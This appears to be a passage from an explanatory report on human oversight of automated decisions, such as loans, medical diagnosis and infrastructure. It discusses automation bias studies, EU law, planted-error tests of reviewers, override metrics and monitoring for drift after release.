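The programme could also select cases by stakes and have people review every loan above $10,000. This rule is easy to explain, but applicants can split a large request into smaller ones. A small loan may also matter more to a market trader than a large one does to an established firm, and errors in small loans add up if the same fault affects thousands of them.

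Selecting by novelty means sending people the cases that least resemble the model's training data. For example, an officer would review a first application from a new kind of business. But the software can only compare what the programme records, so if a factory closure has just put half a town out of work, applications from that town may look ordinary.

Irreversibility is the best criterion for choosing which orange-zone decisions people review, and a short delay can make it easier to apply. If the programme holds each refusal for two days before sending it, an officer can correct a mistake before the applicant gives up a lease. Payments need a check for wrongful approvals, because the programme may never recover the money. Other decisions, such as a request for a missing document, can go out at once.

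Together these rules may select more cases than the team can review. If they select 3,000 and the team can review 2,100, the other 900 should wait, because releasing them automatically would skip review for cases the programme had marked as risky. A manager under pressure may also raise the thresholds until the team can review every selected case, so the audit trail should record every threshold change.

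### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula for comparing better models with better supervision:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. In the table above, 130 of the 300 errors got past selective review, so P(H | F, A) is 43%. With full review it is 15%, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

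The automation level runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they notice failures. If officers approve each decision, the first score is 0.5. But if they can't overrule the system in practice, the second score is 1, which raises the automation level to 1, about what it would be with no reviewer.

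Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000.

| | Share of failures that cause harm | Harmful failures per month | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation | 85% | 25.5 | $1,275,000 |
| Low automation | 15% | 4.5 | $225,000 |

If the extra supervision costs $100,000 a month, the lender comes out $950,000 ahead. All these numbers are invented, and the 15% is optimistic. In the low-automation case, people review only approvals above $10,000, so nobody would catch a wrongful refusal or a bad loan of $10,000 or less, yet the calculation assumes that reviewers catch 85% of all failures.

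The formula also assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails, which leaves out the harm reviewers do by overturning correct decisions. If they wrongly overturned 1% of the lender's 970 sound decisions, they would cause about ten new errors a month while preventing 21. It further assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. Developers who expect a reviewer to catch mistakes may test less, so adding one could raise P(F). Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that automation may affect testing and call for studies of the effect.

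Srivastava and Sah's one real case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012 a configuration error in new software reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system. Srivastava and Sah infer that the release had a 98% chance of failing. They divide the loss by $500 million, their estimate of the most the firm could have lost, and then by 0.9. But a single disaster isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because we would also need to know how many earlier releases went well. They also take the 0.9 from their rating of the firm's automation level. If they had used a probability of harm close to 1, as they suggest for this case, the answer would have been about 88%.

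The article then estimates that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. Both estimates rest on assumed probabilities. They also fit poorly with the article's conclusion that such a firm should shift its spending towards supervision, since testing reduces the expected loss more.

The model is useful for organising a decision, but no data support it yet. To test it, Srivastava and Sah want more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with low automation, and the number of deployments those incidents came from. Most public collections of AI incidents don't record the level of automation. A deployer can start with its own figures if it logs both the errors that reviewers catch and those found later. It also needs a random audit, because neither count includes errors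 that nobody discovers.

### Watching a plant or a power grid

Human approval is too slow for many physical processes. When a large power station suddenly fails, grid frequency can leave its safe range within seconds, so automatic protection has to respond, and the operators decide what to do next.

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If AI changes how equipment runs, the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger a human decision. They advise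 strongly against using large language models for safety decisions.

A person on the loop must be able to respond before harm occurs. A water tank with 60 centimetres of room left, filling at 2 centimetres a minute, will overflow in 30 minutes. The response takes 26 minutes if the alarm takes five minutes to sound and the operator needs five to notice it, eight to find the cause and eight to close a valve by hand. If a fault fills the tank at 3 centimetres a minute, it will overflow in 20 minutes. Even a careful operator would then be too late, so the company needs an automatic cut-off.

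Operators can realistically notice an alarm within five minutes only if they still pay attention to alarms. Suppose an AI system checks 200 pumps every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, or 48 times a day. If a pump really starts to fail once a week, the operators see 336 false alarms for each real fault, and they will soon learn to dismiss them. Reducing that to about three false alarms per real fault would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

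The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults in this way, and warn that false alarms distract people and lead to further mistakes. They don't set a limit on false alarms, however. Their worked example, on generator maintenance, caps network bandwidth use at 80% but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare".

Operators also need information that doesn't come from the system they are watching. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then took steps that uncovered the core. Crootof and colleagues use the accident to show how a mechanical fault, a misleading display and a human mistake can combine. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as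 vibration, temperature, voltage and what they can see and hear.

The last resort is to run the plant by hand. The agencies want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's performance drops too low. They also warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills they would need to run the plant manually. A plant can maintain those skills by scheduling regular shifts without the AI, though those shifts are somewhat less efficient.

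Manual control has its own dangers if nobody has practised it. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS John McCain put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

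### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must let its overseers understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

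Deployers must provide overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duty on automation bias concerns awareness, and a reviewer with 25 seconds per case can be aware of the bias but have no time to counter it. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The ten-person team might therefore meet the written requirements, although a regulator could argue that its oversight isn't effective. The Act also doesn't clearly require people to approve every decision, since oversight has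 to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The EU AI Act's most specific staffing rule covers remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match in any of those areas can do a great deal of harm.

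Technical standards could fill some of the gaps, but only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. That standard covers quality management. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products don't apply until August 2028, eight months after those for listed uses. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that firms asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

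A provider can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This leaves less room for argument than the American "principal basis" test.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a lender is allowed to make such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the applicant usually has the right to ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

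Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender that adds a human reviewer may take its decisions outside the article, and its applicants then lose the right to demand a review. European data protection authorities have said that a token reviewer doesn't count, but no rule sets how many seconds a review must take or how many decisions reviewers must overturn for the review to count. The right also helps only people who suspect a mistake and ask for a review. If 3,000 of the 10,000 daily applicants were refused and 5% of them asked for a 20-minute review, the reviews would take 50 hours a day and occupy seven of the ten reviewers.

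### What the reviewer is there to do

Lawmakers can't specify how much human oversight is enough without also specifying what purpose the person serves. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, as if the result would have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Engineers who study accidents instead hold that adding a person creates a new combined system, which can fail in ways that neither the person nor the machine would alone.

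Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, though Boeing had at first blamed the pilots. The investigators also found that pilots learned too little about the system from the training materials and didn't get the information they needed from the system itself. Having two skilled pilots in the cockpit wasn't enough when nobody had designed the aircraft and the training to work together.

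Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person might have. Some have little to do with accuracy, and they call for different kinds of review.

A reviewer whose job is to correct errors needs time, evidence and the power to change the result. Human review can still leave many errors in place, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency's software accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. An audit later found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but this is a weak guarantee given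 the error rate in the cases people had reviewed.

A justifier explains the decision to the person affected, and can do so after it takes effect. For the baker, this would be an officer who tells her which debt led to the refusal and listens when she says it isn't hers. The officer has to know the real reason, or the explanation will be made up. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. That gives an organisation a reason to have a person present a decision even if that person has no influence over it.

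Other reviewers may be there to slow the system down, to take over when it breaks, or to show respect for the applicant by hearing her in person. A two-day hold on refusals would slow the system as well as a reviewer could, for less money. A hearing can't be automated like this, so a programme that wants one should focus its reviewers' time on refused applicants and check only a sample of routine approvals.

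The bearer of blame needs no time, information or power, so this role is the easiest to fill. The researcher M.C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision, protecting the technology and the people who built it. The US Navy found the captain of the John McCain at fault, but when Crootof and colleagues wrote, nobody responsible for developing or installing the navigation system had faced any known consequences. In the loan programme, officer 118's name is on the baker's refusal. Before holding the officer responsible, an investigator should check how many files the officer had to close that day and who set that number.

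## Testing whether human review catches errors

Suppose the loan tool makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers who check every decision catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 80, but they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98. The total falls from 200 errors to 178. At two minutes a file, the review takes about 333 hours for a net reduction of 22 errors.

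Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers remove more than they add:

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *p* is the share of decisions the tool gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 60%, review helps as long as *w* stays below about 1.2%.

A better tool makes this condition harder to meet. If *p* falls to 1%, the same reviewers leave 40 of the 100 errors uncorrected and add 99 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 139. If a programme improves its software without changing its review process, its reviewers can end up adding more errors than they correct.

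The condition counts all errors equally, but if a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the benefit of catching 120 errors outweighs the harm of reversing 98 correct decisions. The programme could also have a second officer confirm each reversal, since there would be only 218. If that officer restored half of the 98 correct decisions without undoing any of the 120 corrections, total errors would fall to 129.

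### People with AI compared with AI alone

Most studies of AI assistance compare how well people do with the tool and without it. People usually do better with it, but this doesn't show that they catch its errors. To find that out, researchers also have to test the tool alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. By October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. But in the 171 results that included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step, so some of the agents' mistakes probably remain.

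The same three researchers had earlier found this pattern by hand in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour), which analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappeared when they looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 result, from almost entirely different studies, suggests that the shortfall was not limited to early systems.

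In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
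| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, a loan programme should trust human review least when its tool is clearly more accurate than its officers. The results are averages over very different tasks, so the programme would have to measure its own officers and tool to know which row of the table it resembles.

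Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could improve on an AI model's answers. They gave questions on facts, long texts and deception by AI systems to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was wrong and the participants right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The rules they tried, based on confidence, gained 0.4 points. The model was often about as confident when wrong as when right.

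Participants also saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions, and participants did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong. They were not specialists, so a trained loan officer might do better.

### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

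Specialists also miss many of an AI system's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology on exam-style questions. Each doctor answered first, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

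That is a good result for the doctors, but the paper's counts imply that the AI alone would have scored 87.5%. One can rearrange them to treat the doctors as reviewers of the AI:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The doctors caught 31 of the AI's 92 errors (34%) but were wrong in 10% of the cases where it was right, so total errors rose from 92 to 128. They were answering questions with the AI's help, and nobody had asked them to check its answers, so a real review process might do better. Even so, review would reduce errors here only if the doctors caught far more of the AI's mistakes or wrongly reversed far fewer of its correct answers.

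Sources made the doctors more trusting. When the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who already half-believes an answer may read its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. But a deployer shouldn't assume that adding citations will make reviewers more critical.

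Low published rates of automation bias can be misleading, because they often include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%) met the study's strict definition of harm from accepting a wrong AI answer, but the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so the rate was 10% of the cases in which such harm could occur. The tool was still clearly useful for patients, as pathologists using it corrected 477 of the 5,264 readings and made 32 worse.

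In contrast, experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, were wrong more often than right when they switched to the AI's side. They made 560 assessments with AI advice and switched in 67, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, again as a share of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, but when they did, their estimates were further off under time pressure.

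Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice more directly by planting it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted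 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect might be larger or smaller in a hospital whose tool is wrong much less often, because staff would see fewer wrong suggestions but would also have less reason to look for them.

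The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one if correcting it took extra work. This is another reason to require the same paperwork for agreeing with the tool as for overruling it.

These experiments mostly use written cases, and doctors may behave differently with a patient in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about rare errors, because a few wrong diagnoses taken from the chatbot would hardly change the notes as a whole.

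### Reviewers with preferences of their own

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of these people as employees or borrowers, and paid them more if they chose well.

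The researchers randomly assigned each professional to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't protect the applicants. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, they favoured men and became biased against Italian applicants. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

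Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and the fair AI didn't remove the bias over nationality. So the same overseers passed on some of the AI's discrimination and added some of their own. A programme that treats every override as healthy independence would miss this.

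The 13 participants interviewed said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned how decisions had turned out. A loan programme can fix both problems fairly cheaply by writing down the acceptable grounds for an override, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and telling officers how the cases they decided turned out.

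### Do people lose the skill to check?

Reviewers who rely on a tool for years may lose the ability to spot its mistakes or work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can become cancerous.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software for spotting growths during colonoscopies, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

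The study was not randomised. Later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. Busier doctors may have had less time for each examination. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Either change would affect a patient examined without the software in much the same way, but a hospital could restore habits more easily than skills.

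A later trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate after it was removed was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. The trial had too few doctors to exclude a modest loss of skill, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

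Detection rates may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a comment on a three-year Japanese study, agrees that the doctors kept their overall detection rate when the software was off. But they found more than twice as many invasive cancers without it as with it. The comment suggests that the software draws attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese study was observational, so this is a hypothesis.

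The evidence on colonoscopy is mixed and covers only one skill. Whichever study is right, a deployer whose staff would need to take over from the AI in an emergency should periodically test how well they work without it.

### A division of labour that worked

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they detected 29% more cancers.

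More detections could simply mean more harmless ones, so the researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for almost 106,000 women, divided at random between the two methods:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
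|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. But the trial set out to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The new method also took much less work.

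The trial shows that a whole process can improve when people and software do different parts of it. A radiologist still looked at every image, including those the AI rated low-risk, and the extra reader looked at the images with the highest risk. In terms of the opening formula, the redesign raised the catch rate without adding wrongful recalls. The trial didn't test how often radiologists catch the AI's errors, and it had no group in which the AI read alone.

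The design is also unusual, used in only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, where people and AI were given separate parts of the task in advance. Those three had better results than average, but they are too few to prove anything. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI divided the work, though they warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. The loan programme could similarly have the software check the arithmetic and look for missing documents while officers verify whose debts are in the file.

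### Planting known errors

A deployer can't read its own catch rate off any of these studies, because it depends on the staff, the tool and the workload. It can measure the rate by slipping known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, much as the trial in Pakistan did with ChatGPT's recommendations. For the loan programme, the test could go like this:

1. Collect 50 old applications whose correct outcome is certain, for instance because two experienced officers agreed on it without seeing the score.
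2. Attach a wrong recommendation to each. Some should copy errors that have really happened, such as a stranger's debt. The file has to contain a clue, like a date of birth that doesn't match, or nobody could catch the error.
3. Add several hundred old applications with correct recommendations, to measure wrongful reversals.
4. Feed them in over a few weeks. Reviewers should know that such tests take place but not when.
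5. Keep a separate list of the planted cases, and block them from reaching a real applicant or the programme's statistics.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but with only 50 cases the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. In the opening example, reviewers with a catch rate of 72% would reduce the 200 errors to 154. With a catch rate of 46%, the total would rise to 206, slightly worse than having no reviewers. The programme would need about 370 planted errors to narrow the interval to five points either side.

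The rate of wrongful reversals needs even more attention, because it applies to far more decisions. If reviewers overturn five of 500 correct decisions, their rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.3%. Over 9,800 correct decisions, that range means about 40 to 230 new errors. A test that includes only planted errors cannot measure this rate, so a reviewer who rejects every decision would get a perfect score.

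Some officers should get the same 50 applications without a recommendation. If they decide 80% of the cases correctly, and officers who saw the wrong recommendation decide only 60% correctly, the recommendation is misleading people, and it might help to hide it until the officer has formed a view. If the unaided officers also score 60%, the cases are hard, and officers need better information or more time.

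The results measure the team's performance but are weak evidence about any one reviewer. With ten reviewers, each would get five planted errors, and someone who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere between 23% and 88%. If managers use individual scores to discipline people, reviewers will also hunt for planted cases and warn each other about them.

The test covers only the errors its designers thought of. It can also be too easy if it includes too many errors, because people tend to miss more when errors are rare. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the altered set were wrong. Five planted errors a day among 2,100 reviewed files would be much closer to real conditions. The programme should then compare the test result with the errors later found through complaints and audits. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but applicants keep reporting a type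 that nobody planted, the next test should include that type.

### What override rates and review times can hide

Most organisations don't plant errors. They watch how often reviewers overrule the AI, because the logs already contain this number. But two teams with the same override rate can have opposite effects:

| Out of 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 120 | 20 |
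| Correct decisions overturned | 98 | 198 |
| Override rate | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Errors at the end | 178 | 378 |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Setting a target would make the rate less informative, since officers required to overrule 3% of decisions will do so whether or not the tool is wrong. The rate becomes useful when the programme has a second team judge random samples of both overrides and agreements without knowing which is which. The programme should also break the overrides down by group. Given the Commission's experiment, it should look more closely at officers whose overrides mostly favour applicants from their own country.

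Very short review times are good evidence that officers aren't reading the files, but long times are much weaker evidence that they are, because an officer may have opened a file and left it open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of two minutes could come from 90 files at 20 seconds each and ten at 17 minutes each. That might be sensible if the ten were the difficult ones, or it might mean that nobody looked at the 90. It is more informative to check whether officers spend longer on the files that turn out to contain errors.

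### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because they give governments that adopt algorithms a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results (Green, 2022). The vendor can point out that a person makes the final decision, and the agency can point out that it followed the rules, so the blame falls on an officer who had little chance of catching the error. Green adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

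He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. Then the public must be able to review that justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the agency adopts the algorithm. The loan programme would have to publish its catch rate and rate of wrongful reversals before launch. If it couldn't show that its officers improved on the tool, it would have to find another safeguard or give up the plan.

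Others think that better design and testing can make human oversight work. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU's AI law to require tests of human overseers. It cites child welfare workers in Britain who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It also reports an experiment that supports Green's view. People in the experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

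The best experimental evidence that design can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT on six cases, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a coloured light showing its rating. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

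This shows that doctors who know when to be suspicious do better. But the light was based on ratings by three other language models, so software helped detect the errors. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green on a wrong answer, and the doctor may trust that answer more than they would have without the light. The trial also covered only six cases per doctor, too few to show whether doctors still pay attention to the light after a thousand cases.

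Green's factual premise is strong for the most common arrangement, in which one person sees a recommendation and accepts or rejects it. MASAI shows that it doesn't hold for every way of combining people and AI. But the Swedish researchers had to test the whole process on 106,000 women to learn this, and Green wants agencies to produce that kind of evidence before they use an algorithm. He and the advocates of better design therefore differ mainly on what should happen when nobody has the evidence yet. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has it, while a rule like the EU's lets the deployer start with an overseer whose success at catching errors nobody has measured.

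His approach has drawbacks. Legislators may be no better than agencies at judging a catch rate. Public approval also takes time, and applicants stay with the old process meanwhile, even if it makes more mistakes. He also wrote it for governments, and no democratic body votes on a private bank's software. For a bank, the closest equivalent would be a regulator that asks for the results of a planted-error test before accepting human review as a safeguard.

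## Detecting problems after release and escalating them

A system that passed every stage gate can still get worse in use. Drift is a change in the data or the setting that makes a system's performance differ from what its testers measured. The loan tool's inputs drift if a credit bureau changes how it records debts. Drift can also occur when the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. After interest rates rise, an applicant with the same income and savings is less likely to repay. People sometimes cause drift on purpose. Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, uses AI to detect market manipulation, and Lanzolla and colleagues note that manipulators may shape their trades to resemble those the model has learned to accept.

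### What to watch

| What to watch | When it arrives | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same day | Missing fields, new kinds of applicant | A new branch changes the mix without harming accuracy |
| Outputs | Same day | A jump in refusals | A recession may justify more refusals |
| Overrides | Same day | Recommendations that officers distrust | Officers may have stopped reading the files |
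| Complaints | Weeks or months | Errors that nobody thought to test for | People who don't know about the score can't complain about it |
| Outcomes | A year or more | Whether the predictions were right | Only approved applicants have any |

Outcomes matter most, because a loan tool exists to predict who will repay, but they arrive last. Suppose the programme makes 1,000 loans a month and borrowers who default do so after about a year. In March, a fault raises the default rate on new loans from 5% to 8%. By the time staff can see the problem in defaults on the March loans, the programme has made another 12,000 loans, and about 360 more of those borrowers will default than if someone had fixed the fault at once.

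The overall default rate can improve while this happens. If 50 of 1,000 loans made a year ago have defaulted, the rate is 5%. Adding 4,000 recent loans, of which only 20 have had time to default, lowers the rate to 1.4%. The programme should therefore compare loans of the same age, such as this year's loans at six months with last year's at six months.

The early warning from missed payments can also fail. If the programme gives new borrowers a three-month payment holiday, their missed payments drop to zero in those months and the tool seems to make no errors.

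The programme could learn whether it refuses too many good borrowers by approving a small random share of the applicants just below the threshold and seeing how many repay. It will lose money on some of these loans, so it should set a limit on the losses in advance.

### When the system changes what it predicted

Successful treatment can make a tool look less accurate than it is, and retraining can then reduce its accuracy. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors prevent 30 of these cases, so only 30 of the flagged patients develop sepsis. If the vendor retrains the model on the hospital's records, the new version will underestimate how much risk such patients face without early treatment and may stop flagging them.

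A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If the loan programme charges higher interest to applicants with bad scores, the larger payments may push some of them into default, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

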